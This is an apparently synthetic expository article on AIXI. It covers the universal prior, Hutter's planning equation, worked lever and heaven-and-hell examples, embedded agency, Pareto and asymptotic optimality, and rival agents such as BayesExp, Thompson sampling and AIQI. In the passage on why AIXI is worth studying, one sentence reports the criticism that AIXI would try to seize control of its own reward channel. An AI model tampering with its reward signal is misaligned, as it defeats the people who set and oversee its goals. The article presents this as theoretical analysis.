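# Comparing AIXI with other agents on the same problem

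## What AIXI is, and what it means for two agents to face the same problem

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent. The agent starts with no particular knowledge of its surroundings, considers every environment that a computer program could generate, treats those with shorter programs as more likely, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI in 2000 and described it at length in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). The name combines "AI" with the Greek letter ξ (xi), Hutter's symbol for the agent's initial beliefs. No physical computer can run AIXI, because it requires unlimited computation.

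AIXI is an ideal that can be compared with agents people can build. Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and critics have looked for problems on which simpler agents would collect more reward. To compare two agents in this way, we must give them the same problem. This is hard to do because AIXI differs from a program on a laptop both in how much it can compute and in its position relative to the world it acts on.

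### Agent, environment and value

In Hutter's setting, an agent and an environment interact in cycles. In cycle *t*, the agent sends an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ (a camera frame, for instance) and a numerical reward $r_t$. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every possible history.

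An environment is the same kind of object seen from the other side. For every history and every new action, it gives the probability of each percept that might follow. Multiplying these probabilities from the first cycle to the last gives the probability of a whole run of percepts:

$$\mu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})=\prod_{t=1}^{m}\mu(e_t\mid a_1e_1\ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}a_t)$$

Here $\mu$ is the environment, $e_{1:m}$ stands for the percepts of cycles 1 to *m*, and the double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which the environment assigns no probability. A percept may depend on any earlier action or percept, but not on later ones.

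This definition is broad enough to include environments that have no simple internal state and never repeat themselves. Hutter has in mind an agent with video input that lives for about $2^{32}$ cycles, while there are some $2^{65536}$ possible combinations of action and percept. Such an agent will almost never see the same frame twice, so it gains little from a method that learns by revisiting familiar situations.

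The score of a policy in an environment is its value, the total reward it can expect to earn there. For a policy $\pi$ and a lifetime of *m* cycles,

$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}=\sum_{a_{1:m},\,e_{1:m}}(r_1+\cdots+r_m)\;\pi(a_{1:m}\,\|\,e_{1:m-1})\;\mu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The sum runs over every possible history. Each history contributes its total reward, multiplied by the probability that the policy and the environment together produce it. Many authors discount later rewards, which lets the lifetime be infinite.

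The goal is to maximise total reward, not just the next reward. In Hutter's example, an agent plays a series of chess games in which each move takes one cycle and a reward arrives only after a win. An agent that maximised only its next reward would play badly, since almost every move earns nothing. Rewards are part of the percept, so the environment determines what counts as success, and two agents in the same environment are scored by the same rule.

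### The universal prior

If the agent knew $\mu$, it could in principle work out the policy with the highest value. AIXI does not know $\mu$, so it takes a Bayesian approach. It gives a weight to each environment in a set of candidates, called its hypothesis class, and reweights or drops candidates as percepts come in. AIXI differs from other Bayesian agents in the size of its class, which contains every computable environment, and in its rule for the starting weights.

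The rule depends on a reference machine, written *U*. This is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program written in its language of zeros and ones. A candidate environment is a program *q* that reads the agent's actions on *U* and prints percepts in reply. If the program is $\ell(q)$ bits long, its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, the chance of producing exactly that program by flipping a fair coin for each bit. Every further bit halves the weight. To find how likely AIXI takes a run of percepts to be, one adds up the weights of all programs that would print it:

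$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:t})=e_{1:t}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

This is the universal prior. Ray Solomonoff devised the original version in the 1960s to predict sequences, and Hutter added actions. The programs in the sum are deterministic, but the prior also covers environments that involve chance. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) also write it as a weighted sum over probabilistic environments, and the two sums agree up to a constant factor.

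Solomonoff's main theorem gives a reason to reward simplicity. Suppose some computable source $\mu$ generates a sequence of bits, and let $K(\mu)$ be the length of the shortest program for that source. At each step, the error is the squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities of the next bit. The expected sum of these errors over all time is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$, up to a constant. For a source with a 1,000-bit program, this bound is about 347. Because the total is finite over infinitely many predictions, the errors must shrink to zero.

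Hutter extends the convergence result to the setting with actions, but only along the history that the agent actually produces. An agent never sees the percepts that would have followed the actions it didn't take, so excellent predictions along its own history do not guarantee that it chose the right actions.

AIXI's behavior also depends on the choice of *U*, because a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Any universal machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so the lengths differ by no more than a constant, and Hutter calls AIXI's dependence on the machine slight. That is a fair description of its predictions over a long life, but over a short one a difference of a single bit can change what the agent does, as the example below shows.

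### The equation, and one decision by hand

AIXI is the universal prior plus planning. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, print the definition on one line. In cycle *k* of a life of *m* cycles, AIXI's action is

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of every program *q* that, on receiving the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, prints exactly the observations and rewards $o_1r_1$ to $o_mr_m$. The square bracket holds the rewards from the present cycle to the end. Each sum over $o$ and $r$ averages over the percepts that might arrive in one cycle. Each "max" picks the best action for a later cycle, given what the agent will have seen by then. The "arg max" on the far left returns the best action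 for the present cycle.

The formula has no separate rule for learning. Actions and percepts from before cycle *k* stay fixed at what happened, so programs that would have printed different percepts drop out of the last sum. The remaining programs are still weighted by length.

Suppose, to make the arithmetic possible, that only two programs exist. Program A is two bits long and program B is three. The agent has two levers, left and right, and these are the rewards:

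| | Length | Weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 1/4 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1/8 | 5 | 12 |

With one cycle remaining, the left lever scores 5 × 1/4 + 5 × 1/8 = 1.875 and the right lever scores 0 × 1/4 + 12 × 1/8 = 1.5, so AIXI pulls the left lever. Dividing both scores by the total weight, 3/8, gives ordinary expected rewards of 5 and 4. This division cannot change which score is larger, so the equation doesn't include it.

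With two cycles remaining, AIXI's choice changes. If it pulls left first, it gets 5 under either program and learns nothing, so it pulls left again, for a total of 10. If it pulls right first, the reward reveals which program is the true environment. Under A it gets 0, then switches to left and gets 5. Under B it gets 12 twice. A has probability 2/3 and B has 1/3, so the expected total is 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 24, or about 11.3, and AIXI pulls right first. It needs no separate exploration bonus, because its planning already accounts for the value of information.

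Suppose the right lever then gives a reward of 0. Program B would have printed 12, so it drops out of the sum. Only program A remains, and AIXI pulls the left lever in its last cycle.

The same table shows how the choice of reference machine can affect the decision. If A were one bit longer, the two programs would have equal weight, and an agent with a single cycle to live would choose the right lever instead, for an expected reward of 6 rather than 5.

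### Why AIXI cannot run, and why it stands outside its world

The last sum in the real equation includes infinitely many programs, but a harder problem is that no general method can tell whether a program that has run for a million steps without printing its next percept will ever print it. This is Turing's halting problem. By running more programs for longer, one can approach the weight of a possible future from below, but never learn how much weight is still missing. Choosing an action means comparing sums of this kind, and the difference between two actions may depend on programs that have not finished. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that AIXI cannot be computed even by a procedure that may revise its answer any finite number of times before settling. Planning alone does not create this problem. Hutter notes that a program can compute the best policy when the environment is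 known and computable, and the lifetime and the sets of actions and percepts are finite, though this would take an enormous amount of computation.

AIXI's hypotheses about its environment are all computable, but AIXI itself is not, so none of them can describe an environment that contains AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, concludes that AIXI cannot regard itself as part of its environment or take account of another AIXI there.

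The turn-taking setup also separates the agent from the environment, regardless of what either can compute. Hutter models them as two Turing machines that share one tape for actions and another for percepts. Each also has a work tape that the other cannot access. Wyeth and Hutter compare this arrangement to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating the player. Events in the game can change which button the player presses next, but they cannot alter the player's method of deciding.

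Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this kind dualistic. An embedded agent, by contrast, is part of the environment it acts on. It has no clearly marked input and output channels, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of the same sort of parts as everything around it. Every robot, running program, and person is embedded in this sense.

### A contestant or a limit

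Writers use AIXI in two different ways when they set it beside other agents.

One use of AIXI is to compare it directly with other agents. AIXI has a definite value in a given environment even though no one can run it, so a mathematician can prove that it earns more or less than another policy. Hutter also ranks all policies. One policy counts as at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward under the universal prior is at least as high after every possible history. AIXI comes first because it is defined as the policy that maximises this expected reward. This does not show that the ranking reliably measures intelligence. Hutter believes that it does, and says that a proof would establish AIXI as universally optimal.

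The other use of AIXI is as a limit that real agents may approach as they gain computing power and experience. *From AGI to ASI* treats it as the best available theory of what machine intelligence tends towards. On that account, a predictor that handles more and more kinds of data replaces the universal prior, and search and planning while the system runs replace the long chain of "max" and sum operations. The paper grants that versions of AIXI with a computable prior remain impractical. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* calls AIXI the "standard model" of ideal agency but proposes a rival theory, objecting that the true environment may lie outside AIXI's hypothesis class.

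Evidence about AIXI as a contestant can be nearly irrelevant to AIXI as the limit that agents approach as they improve, and vice versa. If a three-line program outscores AIXI in some environment, AIXI has lost as a contestant, but this hardly counts against it as a limit, because stronger agents might lose to the program in the same way. A stronger objection to AIXI as a limit would be a reason to think that agents stop resembling it as they improve, for instance because they must reason about their own hardware, and a table of scores would not reveal that.

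AIXI cannot exist, but Yudkowsky (2015), an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, gives a reason to study it. He compares it to the perfect rolling sphere of elementary physics, which is unrealistic but comes before the complicated cases. The article *unbounded analysis* makes the argument at length, using chess as its main example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no arrangement of gears could play chess, because one move does not necessarily follow from another. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the whole tree of legal moves. No machine could complete that search, and 47 years passed before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, but Shannon understood what a chess program had to do, which Poe had not. On this view, someone who cannot solve a problem even with infinite computing power is still confused about what the problem is.

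The article gives three more reasons. First, a precise definition makes criticism harder to evade. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of its own reward channel, nobody could reply that they had meant something else. Second, stronger agents may show fewer quirks of their particular algorithms, just as later chess programs seemed simply to make good moves. Third, some behaviour people expect of advanced systems is hard to reproduce in a small program that runs today.

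The same text acknowledges two drawbacks. Nobody can run the code, so testing can't catch mistakes, and it is easy to assume away the part of the problem that was confusing. To guard against the second, the article separates unlimited computation from other unrealistic assumptions, such as that the agent knows its environment perfectly, that it can simulate all of it, that the environment waits for each move, or that the agent interacts with the world only through its senses and actions. The first of these assumptions doesn't apply to AIXI, which has to learn what environment it is in, but the other three do.

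The chess example therefore supports using AIXI to prove theorems about learning and planning, but it gives much less support to comparing two agents when only one has a body. A chess player is outside the board, so Shannon lost nothing of interest by ignoring the player's body. For an agent that could break its own hardware, the boundary between agent and environment may be the hard part of the problem. *unbounded analysis* concedes that nobody has a solution, even with unlimited computing power, once an agent can take drugs or drop an anvil on its own head.

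### Three senses of "the same problem"

Saying that one agent did better than another assumes that both had the same task. In *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021), the philosopher Joar Skalse asks whether any theory of rational choice could avoid ever losing to another, and he distinguishes three senses of "the same task".

Two situations are physically equivalent if their environments have the same states, the same actions with the same consequences, and the same payoffs for corresponding outcomes. They are experientially equivalent if the agents make identical observations before they decide. They are epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition. Physical equivalence usually implies experiential equivalence, which usually implies epistemic equivalence. Skalse's exception is a problem with two boxes, where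 the contents of one depend on what a particular theory permits.

The levers give a simpler exception. Suppose two versions of AIXI with different reference machines each act for one cycle in environment A. On the machine *U*, program A has two bits and program B has three; on the machine *U′*, the lengths are swapped. The levers and payoffs are the same for both agents, and neither has observed anything yet, so their situations are physically and experientially equivalent. But the agent on *U* gives A a probability of 2/3, so it pulls the left lever and earns 5. The agent on *U′* gives A a probability of only 1/3 and expects 8 from the right lever, so it pulls that one and earns nothing.

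By the physical standard, the agent on *U* decided better, scoring 5 against 0 for the agent on *U′*. By the epistemic standard, the two never faced the same problem, and the gap reflects their initial beliefs rather than how well they chose. In environment B, the agent on *U* would have scored 5 and the agent on *U′* 12.

Equivalence can also fail when two agents have the same beliefs but different environments. Suppose two copies of the agent on *U* run for two cycles each, one in A and the other in B. Both begin with the right lever, because they have the same beliefs and neither has observed anything yet. One ends with 5 and the other with 24. Their decisions were equally good, so the difference comes from their environments.

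The natural starting point for comparisons with AIXI is the physical standard, under which we fix one environment $\mu$ and compute the value of each policy in it. The epistemic standard would rule out comparing AIXI with an agent that already knows the environment, because the two differ only in what they know. Read strictly, it would also rule out most comparisons with embedded agents, because a robot, for example, can have beliefs about its own program, while none of AIXI's hypotheses contains AIXI.

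### Computing power and ways of affecting the world

Skalse's definitions do not specify how much computation each agent may use. In Hutter's protocol, the environment waits however long an agent takes to choose an action. Two agents can therefore be in physically and experientially equivalent situations while one searches every line of a chess game to its end and the other looks three moves ahead. Epistemic equivalence accounts for computation indirectly, because an agent that has searched the whole game knows who wins, while one that has not can only estimate. But this makes computing power part of belief and gives no way to hold it equal between agents.

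Holding computing resources equal requires an extra rule. One such rule caps the length of the agent's program and its running time per action, as in Hutter's AIXI*tl*, a computable relative of AIXI. Another lets the environment keep changing while the agent thinks. These rules may favour different agents, because an agent loses nothing by thinking longer within a cap, but in a moving environment every second of thinking counts against it.

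The second gap is that physical equivalence compares only the consequences of actions, while an embedded agent also affects the world in other ways. Its processor warms the room. Someone can read its program and predict what it will do, or copy it. AIXI has no such effects, because it affects its environment only through its actions.

A comparison can include such effects in the environment, but then the robot's environment contains a processor that AIXI's lacks, so the two are no longer physically equivalent. If the comparison leaves the effects out, the environments are equivalent, but only because a real difference between the agents has been removed.

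Giving AIXI a simulated body closes part of the gap. An environment in which all reward stops after the action "drop the anvil" is computable, so AIXI can consider it, and it can learn to avoid anvils if it gets a warning in time. But the equation cannot represent an anvil that damages the agent's way of choosing, because every later "max" in the formula assumes that the future AIXI will still pick the best available action, whatever has happened to the hardware.

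## AIXI against an agent that already knows the environment

The simplest agent to compare with AIXI is Hutter's AIμ, which already knows the true environment μ. It plans exactly as AIXI does, by searching every possible future, but it uses μ instead of the universal prior. Both agents have unlimited computation, the same actions and the same rewards, and both start with no observations. They differ only in what they know, so they face the same problem by Skalse's physical standard.

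An agent that knows the environment μ follows the policy with the highest expected reward in μ, so its value $V^*_\mu$ is at least as high as AIXI's value $V^\xi_\mu$. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, Hutter judges agents like AIXI by how small the shortfall $V^*_\mu-V^\xi_\mu$ is.

With the two levers from the previous section, AIXI earns 5 over two cycles in environment A and 24 in environment B, while the informed agent earns 10 and 24. So AIXI's shortfall is 5 in A and 0 in B. An agent that pulled left twice would have a shortfall of 0 in A and 14 in B.

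Even partial knowledge of the environment gives an agent an advantage over AIXI. Hutter notes that a policy based on a closer estimate of μ than AIXI's prior will outperform AIXI in μ, but will probably do worse in other environments. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares AIXI with Google's self-driving car system, which starts out knowing a good deal about our world. For that reason, nobody would want to ride in a car that AIXI operated instead, but Google's system would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

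A loss to a better-informed agent is therefore weak evidence of how well AIXI reasons. More useful questions are whether AIXI's shortfall shrinks with experience and whether another agent that doesn't know the environment in advance could do better.

### Self-optimising policies

Hutter calls a policy self-optimising for a class of environments $\mathcal M$ if its average reward per cycle approaches the informed agent's, whichever environment in the class is the true one:

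$$\frac{V^*_\nu-V^\pi_\nu}{m}\to 0\quad\text{as } m\to\infty,\ \text{for every } \nu\in\mathcal M$$

Here *m* is the lifetime in cycles. An agent can meet this standard despite any finite loss. For example, an agent that performs badly in its first 10,000 cycles still qualifies if it matches the informed agent from then on.

A Bayesian agent for $\mathcal M$ gives every environment in $\mathcal M$ some positive weight and maximises its weighted average value across them. Hutter's main theorem is that if any policy is self-optimising for $\mathcal M$, even an unknown one, then the Bayesian agent is self-optimising too.

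The proof is short. Suppose a rival policy falls short of the informed agent by $\Delta_\nu$ in each environment ν. The Bayesian agent has the highest weighted average value of all policies, so its weighted average shortfall cannot exceed the rival's. The true environment μ accounts for only part of that average, and no environment contributes a negative amount. Therefore

$$w_\mu\,(V^*_\mu-V^\xi_\mu)\;\le\;\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal M}w_\nu\Delta_\nu$$

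where $w_\nu$ is the weight of environment ν. If the rival's shortfall per cycle vanishes in every environment, the right side divided by *m* goes to zero, and the left side must follow.

Dividing by $w_\mu$ gives a bound on the actual shortfall, but this bound can be very loose. Under AIXI's weighting, an environment with a 20-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. The bound on the Bayesian agent's loss is then about a million times the rival's average loss. This factor makes no difference in the limit, but a loss that large could easily span the agent's whole lifetime.

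The theorem is useful only for classes in which a self-optimising policy exists. Hutter shows that one exists for ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action. The process is ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often, so the agent can recover from any mistake. A row of gambling machines with fixed but unknown odds is a simple example.

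In a life of $m$ cycles, Hutter's crude self-optimising policy for this class acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ cycles, estimates how the environment responds to each action, and then follows the best policy for those estimates. If the life is a million cycles, the random phase takes 10,000 cycles, or 1% of it, and the estimates are accurate to about 1%. The shortfall per cycle relative to the informed agent is therefore also around 1%, up to a constant that depends on the environment. By the theorem, the Bayesian agent also approaches the informed agent's average reward.

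If an agent discounts later rewards, a further condition is that it must look further ahead as it gets older. Suppose an agent multiplies the weight of a reward by 0.99 for each cycle of delay. Half of the total weight always lies within the next 69 cycles, so an experiment whose benefits take thousands of cycles to arrive is never worth making. If the weight of cycle *k* is instead $1/k^2$, about half of the remaining weight at cycle 1,000 lies in the next 1,000 cycles, and at cycle 10,000 it lies in the next 10,000. Hutter's result for ergodic processes covers the second way of discounting but not the first, which is standard in reinforcement learning.

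All of this concerns a Bayesian agent whose hypothesis class is $\mathcal M$. AIXI's hypothesis class contains every computable environment, and no policy is self-optimising for that class.

### Heaven and hell

Hutter's 2000 paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, gives an example with two environments. The agent can choose 0 or 1, and its first choice fixes its reward for the rest of its life.

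| | First action 0 | First action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment 0 | 1 in every cycle | 0 in every cycle |
| Environment 1 | 0 in every cycle | 1 in every cycle |

The informed agent knows which environment it is in. It chooses action 0 in environment 0 and action 1 in environment 1, so it receives a reward of 1 per cycle in both.

An uninformed policy must make its first choice the same way in both environments, since it has not yet observed anything. If it chooses action 1 with probability *p*, it earns an average of *p* per cycle in environment 1 and 1 − *p* in environment 0. These averages add up to 1, compared with 2 for the informed agent. An uninformed policy can guarantee an average of at most 1/2 per cycle, which it achieves by tossing a fair coin. A policy that does not randomise earns 1,000 over 1,000 cycles in one environment and nothing in the other.

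Suppose AIXI gives environment 0 a probability of 2/3. It chooses action 0 and expects a reward of 2/3 per cycle, the most that any policy could expect with those beliefs. If the true environment is environment 1, AIXI receives zero reward in every cycle. It learns from the first reward which environment it is in, so from the second cycle on it knows as much as the informed agent, but its actions can no longer change its rewards.

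More computing power would not have helped AIXI, because it cannot work out which environment is the true one from an empty history. With one bit of information identifying the environment before its first action, AIXI would have performed as well as the agent that already knew the environment, without any change to how it chooses actions.

The example also shows that no policy is self-optimising for AIXI's own class. Both environments are computable, so they belong to the class of all computable environments, and no policy can approach the informed agent's average in both.

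An agent that doesn't know the environment can lose a lot of reward even when its mistakes are reversible. Hutter describes a set of environments in which one action out of a very large number earns a reward of 1 and every other action earns 0. The informed agent takes the rewarded action from the first cycle, while any other agent can only try the actions one after another. If there are $2^{20}$ actions, then for every fixed order there is an environment in which the agent fails 1,048,575 times before it succeeds. For a predictor, Solomonoff's theorem bounds the total squared error on a source with a 20-bit program at about 7, up to a constant. The difference arises because a predictor sees the correct answer after every guess, whereas an agent that acts learns from a failure only that its choice was wrong.

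### Pareto optimality, and why every policy has it

Since no uninformed policy can match the informed agent in every environment, a weaker standard might be more useful. A policy is Pareto optimal for a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. AIXI can do worse than another agent in some environments and still meet this standard if that agent does worse than AIXI in another.

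Hutter proved that every Bayesian agent is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. A Bayesian agent maximises the sum of its values across environments, each multiplied by the agent's weight for that environment. Every weight is positive, so a policy that beat the agent in this way would have a higher sum than the maximum, which is impossible.

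Pareto optimality can exclude bad policies when the class of environments is small. Suppose the class contains only lever environments A and B, and a policy pulls the right lever first, pulls it again if it pays nothing, and switches to the left lever if it pays 12. Over two cycles, this policy earns 0 in A and 17 in B. AIXI earns more in both, 5 in A and 24 in B, so the policy is not Pareto optimal.

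*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in AIXI's own class, the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality excludes no policy. The proof is by contradiction and applies to any policy, including the perverse lever policy.

1. Suppose that the policy is not Pareto optimal. Then some rival does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one.
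2. The two policies must differ somewhere. There is a shortest history that both could produce, after which they choose different actions while there is still reward to gain. For the perverse policy and AIXI, this history is one pull of the right lever with a reward of 0. AIXI now pulls left and the perverse policy pulls right.
3. Construct a new environment that first plays back the percepts from that history, whatever the agent does. It then checks the agent's next action. If it is the action that the perverse policy would take, the environment pays 1 in every later cycle. Otherwise it pays 0 for ever.
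4. This environment is computable. Its program needs only a finite list of percepts and one action to check. It does not have to compute the policy, so the argument works even for policies that no computer could run.
5. In the new environment, both policies earn the same until they diverge. After that, the perverse policy earns everything and the rival earns nothing. The rival has done worse in a computable environment, which contradicts the first step.

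Leike and Hutter call the new environments "buddy environments" because each one rewards a given policy and punishes a challenger. By the same argument, any challenger to an agent that always does nothing, or to one that loses every game of chess on purpose, does worse than that agent in some environment.

Hutter's theorem remains true, but it no longer distinguishes AIXI from other agents. He had already described Pareto optimality as only a necessary condition. He also proved a stronger property: if a rival does better than the Bayesian agent in some environments, its weighted gains there cannot exceed its weighted losses elsewhere. In the lever example, pulling left twice gains 5 in A and loses 14 in B. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the weighted gain is about 3.3 and the weighted loss is about 4.7.

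Hutter calls this stronger property balanced Pareto optimality. A policy has it when its score on the Legg–Hutter measure is the highest possible. The property separates good policies from bad ones, but only relative to the weights, so a different reference machine can make a different policy optimal.

### Why AIXI can stop exploring

Hutter also suggests a more lenient comparison, which checks at each cycle whether AIXI chooses the action the informed agent would choose given the same history. Each disagreement counts as one wrong decision by AIXI. In the heaven-and-hell example, a bad first choice then counts as one error rather than a lifetime of lost reward. Hutter considers this fairer because an agent with too little information does not deserve much blame for a single wrong decision. He proposes to call AIXI asymptotically optimal if the share of wrong decisions tends to zero. He claims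 that this happens in every environment "of relevance", but gives no proof and allows that strange environments might be exceptions.

AIXI may stop exploring too early, because accurate predictions along its own history do not cover the actions it never takes. But *From AGI to ASI* treats AIXI's planning as a solution to the problem of exploring too much or too little, on the grounds that AIXI naturally stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

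Suppose that the left lever is known to pay 0.6 in every cycle. The right lever pays either 1 in every cycle or 0 in every cycle, and the agent gives the better case a probability of 10%. Each cycle of delay multiplies the weight of a reward by 0.9, and the weights are scaled so that they add up to 1. If the agent never tries the right lever, its value is 0.6. If it tries once, it has a 10% chance of earning 1 from then on. Otherwise it loses one cycle and goes back to the left lever, which is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The expected value of trying is

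$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0.54=0.586$$

The agent expects less than 0.6 from pulling the right lever, so it pulls left. The reward of 0.6 gives it no information about the right lever, so its beliefs stay the same and it pulls left again in the next cycle. If the right lever pays 1, the agent earns 0.4 less than the informed agent in every cycle, even though it makes no reasoning errors and no false predictions about what it observes.

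In this example, a more patient agent would find the better lever. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, trying the right lever is worth about 0.635, so the agent tries it at once. With the weights $1/k^2$, the agent first tries the right lever in cycle 26, when its horizon has become long enough.

Patience is not enough for AIXI to match an agent that already knows the environment, because some environments in AIXI's class may punish an experiment forever. According to Leike and Hutter, Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 and 2013 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) makes the narrower claim that AIXI will not converge to acting optimally under some universal priors. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. An agent that discounts values early rewards most, so it has to start exploiting what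 it knows before it has explored enough. It then relies heavily on its prior, and if it stops exploring, it never gets the evidence that would correct that prior.

This shortfall also comes from missing knowledge, but here the agent could have acquired it. In heaven and hell, the agent could not experiment before the decision that mattered. Here, one pull of the right lever would have shown whether it was good or bad, and the agent would have lost 0.06 if it was bad.

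### Agents that do catch up

Other agents explore enough to satisfy some version of the standard. All versions use the agent's shortfall at each cycle, which is the future reward the informed agent could expect given the history so far, minus the future reward the agent being assessed can expect. The versions differ in what must go to zero in every environment of the class.

| Kind of asymptotic optimality | What must go to zero | Which agents achieve it |
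|---|---|---|
| Strong | The shortfall itself, with probability 1 | No deterministic policy |
| Weak | The average of the shortfalls in all cycles so far, with probability 1 | BayesExp |
| In mean | The expected shortfall | Thompson sampling |

An agent that gives up reward to experiment in cycles 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on can be weakly optimal without being strongly optimal. Its experiments never end, so the shortfall keeps recurring, but they become so rare that the average shortfall approaches zero.

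*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* names Thompson sampling as a remedy for AIXI's lack of exploration. A Thompson sampling agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as though that environment were the true one, updates its beliefs, and draws again. In the lever example, each draw has a 10% chance of picking the environment in which the right lever gives a reward of 1, so the chance that the agent still hasn't tried that lever after 50 draws is about one in 200. Jan Leike and three colleagues proved in 2016 that the method is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that its expected shortfall tends to zero in every environment of a countable class.

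Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, adds an exploration component to a Bayesian agent. Leike and Hutter report that it is weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine, whereas AIXI is not.

Leike and Hutter list strong asymptotic optimality as impossible, citing a 2011 theorem by Lattimore and Hutter. Kim and Lee (2026) state the theorem more precisely in *A Model-Free Universal AI*. On a scale where values run from 0 to 1, no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can bring the shortfall permanently below every fixed margin smaller than 1/4. The theorem does not apply to policies that sometimes act at random.

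Leike and Hutter doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good standard. To achieve it, BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. An agent can also meet the standard by walking into a trap, a part of the environment that it can't leave and where the best policy is simple. The informed agent could do no better from the same position, so the shortfall is zero. In heaven and hell, an extreme case, all policies earn the same after the first action, so every policy meets the standard.

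In the original comparison, the informed agent acts from the start, so its score reflects every disaster it avoids. In the more lenient asymptotic version, it takes over from the other agent at each cycle and inherits any damage that agent has already done. BayesExp may therefore look better than AIXI by this standard and still earn less over its lifetime.

### An agent that learns no model of its environment

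AIXI, BayesExp and Thompson sampling all work from hypotheses about the environment. Much of practical reinforcement learning uses model-free agents, which don't use such hypotheses and instead learn directly from experience how much reward tends to follow each action. Kim and Lee describe a universal model-free agent, AIQI, short for "Universal AI with Q-Induction". A Q-value is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action now and then follows its usual policy.

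AIQI predicts its future rewards from its past. After an action, it waits *H* cycles, adds up the discounted rewards it has received, and rounds the total to one of *M* levels. It then inserts this total into its history, next to the action. It predicts the total for each available action using a Bayesian mixture of predictors, much as AIXI uses a mixture of environments. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted total, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

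Because of the delay, the totals for AIQI's most recent actions are still incomplete when it has to choose. Kim and Lee therefore insert a total only every *N* cycles, where *N* is at least *H*, and run *N* predictors side by side so that one of them is ready in each cycle.

Under the main theorem, AIQI can come arbitrarily close to strong asymptotic optimality. For any margin ε above zero, some settings eventually keep its shortfall at or below ε with probability 1. These settings can be demanding. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem requires at most one random choice in 10,000 cycles, at least 10,000 reward levels, a horizon *H* of about 917 cycles, and an *N* of at least 1,307. With fixed settings, the margin cannot shrink to zero because the agent never stops acting at random. The theorem also does not bound how long the shortfall takes to become small.

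The proof assumes that each mixture contains the true distribution of AIQI's future rewards, an assumption known as a grain of truth. This is hard to meet because those rewards depend on AIQI's own behaviour, which depends on the mixture. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the device. The resulting agent, like AIXI, is theoretical.

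Under the same conditions, AIQI also comes within ε of the best possible value under AIXI's own mixture of environments. Switching from AIQI to AIXI at any sufficiently late time would therefore increase the expected value under that mixture by at most ε.

AIQI can meet its guarantee and still lose an unlimited amount of undiscounted reward, a weakness that Leike and Hutter also found in weak asymptotic optimality. Suppose that an environment gives a reward of 1 in every cycle until the agent presses a certain button, and 0 in every cycle after that. The informed agent never presses it. If AIQI makes one random choice in 10,000 cycles and has two actions to choose from, it can expect to press the button by accident within about 20,000 cycles. Before the accident, the risk lowers AIQI's discounted value by only about 0.005, well within the margin of 0.1. Afterwards no policy can get any reward,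 so the shortfall is zero and the guarantee still holds.

Kim and Lee also prove that AIQI can fail where AIXI succeeds when the agent has to learn from a history that another agent produced. In their example, the agent acts in short episodes. At the end of each episode it earns 1 if it chose action 1 at every step, 0 if it began with action 1 and then deviated, and a small reward, say 0.2, if it began with any other action. The history comes from an agent that often begins with action 1 but completes the sequence only one time in ten. Episodes that began with action 1 therefore earned 0.1 on average, less than the 0.2 from other beginnings. AIQI learns this difference correctly, so it avoids action 1 except when it explores at random. An agent that used the history to learn the rules of the environment would learn that it can complete the sequence itself and earn 1.

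Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies applies when an agent learns from another agent's history. If some policy can learn from that history to match an agent that already knows the environment, the Bayesian agent can too. The ranking of AIXI and AIQI therefore depends on whose experience they learn from.

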